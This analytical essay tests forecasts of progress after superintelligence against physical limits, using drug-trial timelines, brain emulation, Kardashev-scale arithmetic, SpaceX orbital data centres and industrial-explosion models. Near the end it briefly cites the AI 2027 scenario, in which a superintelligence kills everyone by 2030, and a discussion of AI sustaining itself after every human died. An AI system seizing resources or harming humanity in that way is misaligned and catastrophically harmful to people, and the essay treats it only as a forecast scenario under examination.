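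Zasocitinib has taken almost exactly that long. If the FDA decides in March, about seven years will have passed since Nimbus identified the compound, even though the disease's response can be measured within 16 weeks and the FDA gave the application priority. Money was not scarce either, since BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* reports that Takeda paid $4 billion for the drug at the end of 2022.

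The seven years also apply only if the drug works. According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI quotes, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25–30% of those get through phase 3. So 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials succeed. A company with unlimited ideas could test many drugs at once, but if it needs to learn from each failure before it designs the next drug, two failures in a row at the end of phase 2 would add six years.

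Amodei expects trials to go much faster than this. He argues that they are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. A drug that works very well needs fewer patients and is easier to get approved. The mRNA vaccines for COVID took nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If each drug took about a year, there would be time for a few tries within the five to ten years he predicts for a revolution in medicine.

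The vaccines show that companies and regulators can remove most of the administrative delay. But they were unusually quick to test, because in a pandemic enough unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine works. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial treats each patient for a year and should take about three years, with much of the remaining time spent finding 320 patients at 47 hospitals and clinics. AI could plausibly help find the patients faster, but each would still need a year of treatment.

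Ageing is the hardest case. A drug that halved the pace of ageing would make the risk of death double every sixteen years instead of every eight. Suppose researchers gave it to 5,000 people aged 70 and a placebo to 5,000 others, all starting with a 2% yearly risk of death. After three years, about 330 people on the placebo and 310 on the drug would have died. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the drug would look like a failure in a trial of ordinary length. After ten years the figures would be about 1,360 and 1,110, and the effect would be clear.

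The Metaculus forecast of a 65% chance of widely available life extension within five years of AGI looks too high. If a programme began the day AGI arrived and moved at ordinary speed, it would still be in phase 3 trials when the five years ended.

### Could markers or simulations replace the wait?

Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by using a surrogate marker, a measurement that changes early and predicts a later outcome, as blood pressure predicts strokes. If a reliable marker cut phase 3 from three years to one, the seven-year programme would take five. A marker for ageing could save decades, and Amodei guesses that a reliable one is the most important thing the field lacks.

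But a drug can improve a marker without helping the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo. An AI that searched millions of molecules for the best score on a marker would be especially likely to find ones that improve the marker without helping patients. Researchers can use blood samples taken decades ago to check whether a marker of ageing predicts natural deaths, but those samples can't show whether a new drug that lowers the marker also delays death.

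Kurzweil hopes to replace much of the testing with computers. In an interview with Science Friday, he said that researchers would go through "all kinds of diseases using simulated biology", and mentioned the AI program AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins. But a protein's shape explains only a small part of how a body responds to a drug over several years. Amodei is more cautious and expects better models of cells and animals, and perhaps simulations, to reduce the number of failed trials.

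One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is fair, and a superintelligence might well find a way around them. But regulators would want to check any simulator it built against real patients before relying on it, so the first few treatments would probably still need long trials.

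### Two earlier promises

In December 1969, campaigners took out newspaper advertisements urging President Nixon to try to conquer cancer by 1976, the 200th birthday of the United States. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, which began the government's "war on cancer". The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Doctors can now cure most children with leukaemia, but there is still no general cure for cancer.

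The Human Genome Project did much better on its technical goal. Scientists planned to finish reading human DNA by 2005 and announced in 2003 that they had, though a few difficult stretches took until 2022. But Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, also predicted in 2000 that medical treatment would be completely transformed in perhaps 15 or 20 years. By 2020, doctors had drugs for particular mutations in some cancers and gene therapies for a few rare diseases, but they still treated most common illnesses without looking at the patient's genome.

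The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 twenty years later. Although this made one input to medical research 100,000 times cheaper, new drugs still took about as long to reach patients. Amodei could reply that cheap sequencing gave biologists more data but no more talent to interpret it. AI would supply that talent, but new drugs would still have to go through the same clinical trials.

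### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a particular brain, scientists need to record its activity, map its wiring, and build a digital model from both, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. They have mapped an adult fruit fly's entire brain and part of a mouse's visual cortex. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, November 2025) describes a supercomputer simulation of an entire mouse cortex. The simulation can't emulate any individual mouse, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

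Recording the brain's activity is further behind than mapping its wiring. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found that nobody has recorded activity across the full brain of any organism at the level of single neurons. It describes faithful emulation of flies, bees and small fish as increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars.

In 2023, Wellcome's *Scaling Connectomics* recommended a complete wiring map of the mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, or 2033 to 2038. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Wellcome estimated the cost at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to check the connections that software had traced. More than 95% of the cost is therefore skilled checking, which AI could take over. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that mapping will cost about $1 per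 neuron by 2030, compared with $100 to $300 under Wellcome's estimates.

Imaging the brain would still take time. Wellcome's plan for the mouse needs 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so the same method would need about 24,000 microscopes for five years. The result would be a map of dead tissue that doesn't directly show how the neurons behaved. Amodei thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

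There is also a logical reason to expect human emulation to come after AGI. A faithful emulation of a capable person would be a program that can do human cognitive work, so it would itself come close to meeting most definitions of AGI. Superintelligence could still arrive after emulation, but it would probably follow soon if a company could run thousands of copies of its best researcher at ten times normal speed.

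## What do Kardashev-scale projections assume?

Some people expect humanity's energy use to grow enormously once superintelligence exists. They often measure this growth on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use as much power as is available from a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). The projected dates for reaching each type depend almost entirely on the growth rate that the forecaster assumes.

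### A scale for radio astronomers

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964, in a five-page paper about radio signals from other civilisations. According to Space.com's explainer *The Kardashev scale*, most of the paper is about how powerful a signal would have to be for radio astronomers of the time to detect it. A civilisation with more power can broadcast in every direction instead of aiming a narrow beam, which makes it easier to find.

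Kardashev defined Type I as a civilisation at about our own level, which he put at 4 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). A Type II civilisation uses about as much power as the Sun gives off, 4 × 10^26 watts, and a Type III civilisation uses about as much as 100 billion Suns give off. The world now uses about 19 terawatts, so humanity passed Type I long ago by that standard, as Ventura (2026) points out in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn’t Describe Aliens. It Describes Us*.

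People who say that humanity hasn't reached Type I are using a later version. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan turned the three types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power in watts. Sagan's Type I is 10^16 watts and his Type II is 10^26 watts, so each tenfold increase in power adds a tenth of a point. Kardashev's original Type I scores only 0.66.

### Why 0.73 is not three quarters of the way

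Kardashev scores are based on the logarithm of power use, so the 19 terawatts (10^13.28 watts) that the world uses gives humanity a score of 0.73. Type I requires 10^16 watts, which is 526 times as much, so humanity has 0.19% of the power it would need. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) and many popular accounts mistakenly describe the score as three quarters of the way to Type I.

The bottom of the scale is misleading too. A score of zero means one megawatt, which is about what 430 people use today. Roughly a billion people were alive in 1800, and each turned food into about 100 watts of body heat. Their body heat alone came to 10^11 watts, a score of 0.5, so zero is not the pre-industrial baseline Sharma calls it.

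Large changes in energy use also change the Kardashev score only slightly. If world energy use rose to two and a half times its present level, roughly what the median Metaculus forecast implies for five years after AGI, the score would rise from 0.73 to 0.77.

### How the growth rate sets the date

If power use grows by a fixed percentage g every year, the wait is

years = ln(P_target / P_now) / ln(1 + g)

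For Type I at 2% a year, that is ln(526) divided by ln(1.02), or 6.27 divided by 0.0198, which is 316 years. Other rates give very different answers:

| Yearly growth | Years to Type I (10^16 watts) | Years to Type II (10^26 watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, Kardashev's assumption | 630 | 2,940 |
| 2% | 316 | 1,480 |
| 2.6%, the average since 1964 | 244 | 1,140 |
| 10% | 66 | 307 |
| 100%, doubling every year | 9 | 42 |

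Kardashev made the same calculation in 1964. He started from 4 terawatts and needed a 10^14-fold increase to match the Sun's power output, which would take about 3,200 years at the 1% annual growth he assumed. If his 4-terawatt figure was right, world power use has since grown by about 2.6% a year, and at that rate the same increase would take about 1,260 years.

The exact definition of Type I matters much less than the assumed growth rate. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so someone could reasonably set the threshold more than ten times higher than Sagan did. A tenfold higher threshold adds 116 years at 2% growth and just over three years with yearly doubling. Cutting the growth rate from 2% to 1% adds 314 years.

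The formula also doesn't exclude impossible growth rates. Kardashev calculated that humanity's power use would match the galaxy's output in about 5,800 years, and the formula gives 81 years if power use doubles every year. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a civilisation that starts on one planet couldn't collect most of the galaxy's output in either period, whatever its technology.

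If power use doubles every year, nearly all of the growth comes near the end. Halfway through the 42 years to Type II, humanity would have less than a millionth of the required power, and in the last year it would have to build as much capacity as in all the previous years combined. A burst of fast growth is therefore weak evidence of when humanity would reach Type II. If power use doubled every year for ten years and then grew by 10% a year, reaching Type II would take about 245 years instead of 42. Whether industry could double every year even for ten years depends on how fast factories can build more factories, which the Kardashev scale doesn't measure.

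### Why such projections move into space

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If humanity became a Type I civilisation by producing 10^16 watts on Earth from fusion, or from any other source except sunlight and its products such as wind, the heat would come to about 20 watts for every square metre of the planet's surface. That is about five times the heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps about 4 watts per square metre. At a typical estimate of 3°C of warming per doubling, the planet would warm by about 15°C, though nobody knows whether the climate would respond in proportion to such a large change.

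Today's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is minor compared with the effect of greenhouse gases. It would match the effect of doubled carbon dioxide if power use reached about 100 times its present level, a Kardashev score of 0.93. That would take 235 years at 2% annual growth, or less than seven years if power use doubled every year.

Waste heat limits how much fusion power humanity could use on Earth, even if fusion plants become very cheap. Supplying ten times the world's present energy use with fusion would add about 0.4 watts of heat per square metre, a tenth of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide. Reaching Sagan's Type I this way would make much of the Earth unbearably hot.

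Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid the problem, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels absorb somewhat more of it than pale desert does. But Earth doesn't have enough land for them. Sunlight in a sunny desert averages about 250 watts per square metre over day and night, so a panel that converts a fifth of it delivers 50. Generating 10^16 watts would take 200 million square kilometres of panels, about a third more than all the land on Earth.

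So a projection that reaches Type I has to assume that people, or their machines, will use the energy in space. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down doesn't solve the heat problem, because most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Computing is one of the few industries that could move to space, since a data centre in orbit only needs to send its results back to Earth.

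Satellites also have to get rid of heat, and in a vacuum they can only radiate it. A satellite that uses 120 kilowatts needs about 100 square metres of radiator at 57°C, even if the radiator emits from both sides and absorbs no heat from the Sun or the Earth. That is manageable for one satellite, but the radiator area has to grow as computers are added.

### Musk's orbital data centres

Elon Musk has done more than anyone to link the Kardashev scale to AI. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, and he wants the combined company to run AI on satellites. The writer Robert Bryce quotes Musk as saying in 2024 that the scale makes it "utterly obvious that essentially all energy generation will be solar". For Type II this is true almost by definition, because the Sun is the only source in the solar system that could supply so much power for long. It need not be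 true of the next tenfold increase in energy generation, which fission or fusion plants on Earth could supply.

In January, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million of them. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that the company called this a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX's product page *Starmind* lists an average of 120 kilowatts for the computers on the first satellite model. A million of these satellites would use 0.12 terawatts, about 0.6% of the power the world uses now, and would raise humanity's Kardashev score by 0.0003. To reach Type II, humanity would need about three million billion times as much power as the fleet would use.

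The application doesn't bind SpaceX to a timetable either. The company asked the FCC to exempt it from the usual deadlines for putting satellites into orbit.

Musk set out the later stages in a memo on 2 February, which SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reprints with small changes. The waits below assume that SpaceX keeps adding the same amount every year and that no satellite ever wears out:

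| Stage | Added each year | Time to match the world's present energy use | Time to Type I |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tonnes of satellites a year, launched from Earth | 0.1 terawatts | 190 years | 100,000 years |
| The most that Musk projects from Earth | 1 terawatt | 19 years | 10,000 years |
| Satellites built on the Moon | 500 to 1,000 terawatts | 1 to 2 weeks | 10 to 20 years |

Almost all of the increase comes from the last stage, in which factories on the Moon make satellites from lunar material and an electromagnetic launcher sends them into deep space. Musk wrote that this would harness a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power. If the fleet grew by 1,000 terawatts a year, it would take almost four billion years to reach 1% of the Sun's output, even if no satellites wore out. If each lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 5,000 terawatts, a score of 0.97, which is just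 short of Type I. Reaching even 1% would require the lunar factories to keep multiplying long after they reached Musk's target.

Even the first stage requires launching a million tonnes a year, over 300 times the roughly 3,000 tonnes that the memo says all the world's rockets put into orbit in 2025. It also assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite. The design on SpaceX's page provides 70, so a million tonnes would carry 70 gigawatts instead of 100.

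SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public offering, names "Kardashev Type II status" as an eventual goal but gives no date for it. SpaceX expects to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", and according to its product page, production could start as soon as late 2027. In the February memo, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. That would give SpaceX very little time to learn how to make the satellites cheaply, at most about a year and a half after the first ones reach orbit.

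The same filing describes Terafab, a chip factory project that SpaceX shares with Tesla and Intel. Its long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, which would match the second stage, but the partners haven't settled any timelines or spending. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* notes that SpaceX also listed orbital computing and lunar industry among the risks for investors. Companies have to disclose risks, so the listing doesn't show that SpaceX doubts its plans, but the promise of Type II deserves no more weight than any other undated goal in a share offering.

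### How much thinking the power could buy

Musk wants the power for computing, and Sharma estimates how much computing each level of the scale could support. His formula is

C = f × P × η

where P is a civilisation's total power, f is the share it spends on computing and η is the number of operations that its computers perform per joule. He sets η at 10^12, well below the best figures that chip makers advertise, because real data centres lose energy to cooling, memory and idle time. He then divides C by 10^16 operations a second, a middling estimate of what a human brain does, to get a number of "brain-equivalents".

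| Level | Total power in watts | Brain-equivalents if all of it goes to computing | Brain-equivalents per person if 1% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 × 10^13 | 2 billion | 0.002 |
| Type I | 10^16 | 1 trillion | 1 |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 38 billion |

The last column assumes ten billion people. Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in each direction, so "one per person" at Type I could mean from one for every hundred people to a hundred each. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimates of the brain's speed, which differ at least a hundredfold depending on which events in a neuron count as an operation.

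Data centres use about 0.24% of the world's energy, and Sharma assumes that 5–30% of their computing in 2024 was suitable for AI. On his central figures, that was 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. He warns against reading these hardware measures as a count of minds, since a very large computer running a poor program is still not intelligent.

His numbers also imply that humanity could get the same computing without climbing the scale. A brain that does 10^16 operations a second on 20 watts does 5 × 10^14 per joule, 500 times as many as Sharma's computers. If chips were that efficient, today's power supply would support as much computing as a Type I civilisation with the chips of 2026. Physics probably allows much better chips. The theoretical limit for ordinary computing at room temperature is about 3.5 × 10^20 bit operations per joule, although one of Sharma's operations takes many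 bit operations.

Like Kardashev's, Sharma's projections are sensitive to the assumed growth rate. He starts from a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and assumes the largest run grows 3.5-fold, 4.2-fold or tenfold a year until 2035. The fastest rate gives a run more than 10,000 times larger than the slowest. Sharma doesn't think chips could plausibly become efficient enough for the fastest rate, and he treats it as a stress test.

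None of this growth has to happen before superintelligence. The forecasts of superintelligence in the next few years are about models that companies would train and run in data centres on Earth, using a tiny share of the world's power. Superintelligence might then lead to a Type I civilization.

### Does using more energy mean progress?

Energy is a sensible measure for the scale's original purpose. Ćirković (2016) defends it as a practical way to classify search targets by their effect on their physical surroundings. A civilisation that used a star's whole output would have to radiate an equal amount of heat, so astronomers could look for the infrared glow whether or not the civilisation wanted to be found.

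Ranking progress by the scale goes further, though Kardashev invited this by extrapolating humanity's own growth. In *Strategies of Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1980), he wrote that finding another civilisation would give people a guideline to how their own might develop. Sagan apparently didn't think power was enough, since he proposed a separate classification of civilisations by how much information they store.

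The clearest problem is efficiency. An LED bulb gives as much light as a filament bulb for about a sixth of the power, so replacing every filament bulb with an LED would lower humanity's score. Americans use about a fifth less energy per person than they did in the late 1970s, while their average income has roughly doubled. Part of that drop in energy use occurred because factories abroad now make many of the things Americans buy, but much of it is a real saving. The score also rises with population, so a world with twice as many people living the same way would count as more advanced.

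The milestones people most want from superintelligence would hardly change a civilisation's Kardashev rating. A superintelligence running in a one-gigawatt data centre would add about two millionths of a point. A drug that slowed ageing would raise the rating only through the energy the extra people used. But a civilisation could reach Type I by running enormous numbers of computers that did nothing useful.

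Energy is a much better measure of a civilisation's ability to move large objects at high speed. A Type I civilisation would use as much energy in half a day as the kinetic energy of a 1,000-tonne starship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light.

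## How quickly could energy and space technology follow superintelligence?

Ajeya Cotra thinks that within a year or two of superintelligence, superhuman AI agents will probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule). Power stations and factories would probably come more slowly, at least at first. In the most detailed calculation of how an automated economy would grow, the electricity supply doubles about four years after AGI arrives. After that, growth could become very fast.

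### How hard are these technologies to build?

JS Denain and Anson Ho wrote Epoch AI's reply to Cotra, though Epoch AI notes that the views are theirs alone. They want researchers to study one technology at a time, in three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely.
2. Assume something definite about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. For example, each AI might be able to replace a remote worker while running on a single H100, a common data-centre chip.
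3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The second step partly answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs as capable as top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Even if the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might succeed, but people would at least know what they disagree about.

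The third step has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes. Their examples also show that a technology can take decades to arrive after someone gets the physics right, and nobody could have worked out from Tsiolkovsky's and Clarke's calculations how much of that time large numbers of AIs would save.

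The most ambitious work of this kind is by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. According to Epoch AI, they worked through the physics of a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe within decades. It would take that long because machines would first have to dismantle a planet to build the solar collectors that power the launches. Armstrong and Sandberg didn't specify how many AIs would do the work or how fast they would think, so their result neither supports nor refutes a date a year or two after superintelligence.

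### Robots that build robots

The case for speed rests mostly on an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster once AI and robots can replace human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought presents as a rough note, divides the process into three stages.

In the first, AIs direct human workers, for example by watching through their phones and giving each one advice. Forethought guesses that workers would become about twice as productive and that better-run firms would produce about three times as much. There would also be about twice as many manual workers, because desk workers would need new jobs. Multiplying these gives roughly a tenfold increase in physical output. That looks optimistic to me, since a cement kiln already running at full capacity won't make ten times as much cement however good its operators are.

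In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including building factories and more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates in two ways how quickly self-replicating robots could double, and both estimates come to about a year. The first uses the output of American manufacturers, who in 2022 produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment. At that rate, physical capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AIs might cut that time by half or more. The second assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who earn $40,000 each. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the need to build factories to make so many robots raises the doubling time to about a year.

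The third stage is nanotechnology. Small things reproduce faster than large ones, and Forethought uses animals to estimate the maximum speed of reproduction. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Denain and Ho consider this weak evidence. Fruit flies show that a complicated object can copy itself in days, but nobody knows whether a machine that makes turbines could do the same.

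How quickly growth accelerates matters as much as how long the first doubling takes. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots become cheap enough to double the growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and a thousandfold increase takes about 5.4 years. The thousandfold increase takes two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling, and seven and a half if it doubles after every five.

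All of these periods start when robots can do the full range of physical work, which may be well after superintelligence. A company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but Forethought points out that manufacturing millions of robots would take years. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research speeds up that rise but may not cause it alone. So if a superintelligence only did research, physical industry might grow at a fairly ordinary rate for some time.

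### Binder's estimate of yearly doubling

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the second stage more carefully. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, uses US government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The table for aluminium, for instance, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into making it. Companion tables show what equipment each industry owns.

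From these tables he can calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, which *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer series on the same subject, calls the von Neumann growth rate. If a year's output is just enough to replace worn-out equipment and build a second copy of every mine, factory and power station, the economy doubles in a year.

Binder gets roughly that answer for 402 American industries using 2017 production methods. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be 20 months, and if they stopped burning fossil fuels, it would be closer to two years than one. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as expected, the result would hardly change, because they are a small part of total output.

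Today's economy grows much more slowly because it is short of workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they invest replaces worn-out equipment, because there are too few workers to staff many more factories. A $30,000 robot that did the work of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, so investors would have a strong reason to build more.

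Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, only AI that can do any work humans can at a competitive cost. The estimate is cautious in one way, because better technology would presumably allow faster growth. With existing technology, the yearly doubling is a maximum for an economy that already has its robots and devotes itself to building more. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, robots and machine tools are scarce at first, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Five years after AGI, the world would have a little under three times as much electricity as now.

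In 1945 the method's inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy he was projecting was similar to the one his data came from, and no country has ever run an economy without workers. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. I think that is right, because we can use the tables to estimate how fast machines could build other machines, but not when robots will be able to run a steel mill or whether governments will let them.

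### Solar power that repays its energy in days

Denain and Ho could think of only one public example of the kind of study they want, another calculation by Binder, this one about energy. It starts from energy payback time, the time an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such panels can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so its output can't double in less than about 0.7 payback times.

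With current technology, a solar-powered grid would take nearly 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, which limits it to doubling about once every 13 months. Most of a panel's material helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder proposes plastic-film panels that would last one year and weigh about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll them on the ground and fasten them with steel staples. Iron-air batteries would store energy for the night, and power lines would carry it 1,000 kilometres. The whole system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

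| What the calculation counts | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, batteries and power lines | 7 days |
| Also the energy to build the factories that make them | 13 days |
| Also the time that processing and construction take | 16 days |
| Also up to 12 days of transport between steps | About a month at most |

This calculation estimates what physics allows, assuming abundant robots and decades of engineering progress. Nobody yet makes the panels' light-absorbing layers at scale. The battery's catalyst would need to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use, though seawater contains much more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

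The economy could take months to double even if the power system doubled in weeks. In a version of Binder's model in which today's factories run at full capacity, the economy can double in about seven months. Making all energy free would cut that only to five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would still take time to produce. Robots and computer chips have long supply chains, and Binder thinks their production could plausibly be harder to speed up than energy production.

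He chose solar power over fusion because fusion remains speculative and would need large plants that take a long time to build. A superintelligence in a hurry might make the same choice. In that case, humanity's energy use could grow many times over while fusion still supplied less than a tenth of it.

### What could cause delays?

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh argues that forecasters underestimate physical constraints. He is mainly criticizing *AI 2027*, which has one ending where a superintelligence sets out to cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and kills everyone by 2030. Kaveh thinks people wrongly reason about superintelligence as they would about chess, where you can be sure that a much better player will beat you even if you don't know how. In his view, however clever a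 superintelligence was, it would still have to haul huge amounts of material around the world.

Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, so his objection applies even if the AI forecasts are right. But its force depends on how long "a long time" is. In Binder's calculation, the power system doubles in about a month even with twelve days of transport between steps, so shipping alone probably wouldn't keep growth near its present rate. His objection is much stronger for the first few years, when there are few robots and they have to be made in ordinary factories.

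Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who now runs an industrial start-up, makes a similar point in an interview summarised in *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (InternetUA, 2026). He says an AI that could design a Dyson sphere would still need bulldozers to build the factory that makes bulldozers. This is true, but input-output tables already measure that dependence. Binder's economy takes about a year to double, instead of a day, because it has to build this kind of equipment.

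A more serious worry is that the robots don't exist yet. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) points out that ordinary people can use ChatGPT but have no comparable robot. Most evidence of progress comes from demonstration videos, which might show the one success in a hundred attempts. Binder replies that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He adds that operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, so the arms are good enough and mostly lack a competent controller. I find this fairly convincing for a superintelligence, but less so for the first AI that meets a definition of AGI based on desk work.

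Well-informed people still disagree widely about how quickly energy and space technology could follow superintelligence. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is close, while Lee thinks AI may never reach it.

New technologies also need testing. A programmer's tools can return detailed error messages within milliseconds, as Quinn (2026) notes in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, while someone who orders a protein from a laboratory waits far longer for results. How quickly a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology therefore depends heavily on whether it could get the technology right the first time or would need many rounds of trial and error. Suppose the lithium blanket of a fusion plant needs five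 rounds of design and testing, each taking a year. To finish in two years, the AI would have to skip most of the rounds or run them in parallel, and it can't run them in parallel if each design depends on the last result.

Permits and planning take time too. Nautilus gives the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which spent $20 million and several years on a plan for its next collider. AI could write such a plan much faster, but governments would still have to agree to pay for the collider.

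Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become vastly richer within a few years, and he concludes that "someone would say yes". He may well be right, but countries have sometimes resisted such temptations. Nobody has flown a nuclear pulse rocket since the 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, although several states could have built one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more cautious than Binder, concluding that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is not yet justified. It finds most of the nine objections it examines unlikely to be decisive, but leaves regulation and physical bottlenecks as open questions.

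### A thousand times more energy, in 2031 or 2177

In 2023 Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation*, compared forecasts with Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo in a dialogue called *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. They also forecast when humanity, or its descendants, would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

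Kokotajlo's and Erdil's AI forecasts were 36 years apart, but their energy forecasts were 146 years apart. Kokotajlo expected the thousandfold increase in energy about 4 years after AI could do the remote jobs, while Erdil expected it about 114 years after. So most of their disagreement about energy was about what AI could do in the physical world once it existed.

Kokotajlo later explained that he expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so fitting it into those three years would require doubling about every three and a half months. That is more than three times as fast as Binder's estimate for existing production methods. It would be possible only if superintelligence greatly improved those methods almost immediately.

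One commenter on the forecast put the chance of a thousandfold increase in energy use within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1%. World energy use has never doubled in less than about 18 years, and at a thousand times present consumption, known reserves of oil, gas and coal would last three months. Another commenter replied that an economy run by a million superintelligences need not resemble human industry, and that large-scale fusion or even Dyson spheres were quite plausible within five years of AGI if governments didn't hold back growth. The record of past doublings is a weak objection, since a shortage of human workers limited all of them. The limited reserves of fossil fuels are a good reason to expect the growth to rely on other energy sources, but not to rule it out.

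The lack of room on Earth is a bigger obstacle. A thousand times today's energy use would be about 19,000 terawatts, nearly twice the Type I threshold on the Kardashev scale. Binder's solar film would supply only about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all of Earth's land. Producing the rest on Earth from fusion would heat the planet disastrously. So a thousandfold increase by 2031 would in practice require enormous industries in space or on the oceans by then.

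### If AI speeds up only the thinking

A short formula shows how much a faster designer helps a project that also has to build and test things:

total time = T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here T is how long the project would take without AI, p is the share of that time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster AI does the thinking. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster processor speeds up a program when only part of the program can use the extra speed.

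Suppose a fusion programme would take 15 years, half of it spent on thinking, and AI makes the thinking ten times faster. The programme would then take 15 × (0.5 + 0.05), or 8.25 years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another nine months, because building and testing would still take 7.5 years. Nobody has measured the real share of thinking in a fusion programme. If it were 80%, the same tenfold speedup would cut the total to 4.2 years, and if it were 20%, to 12.3 years.

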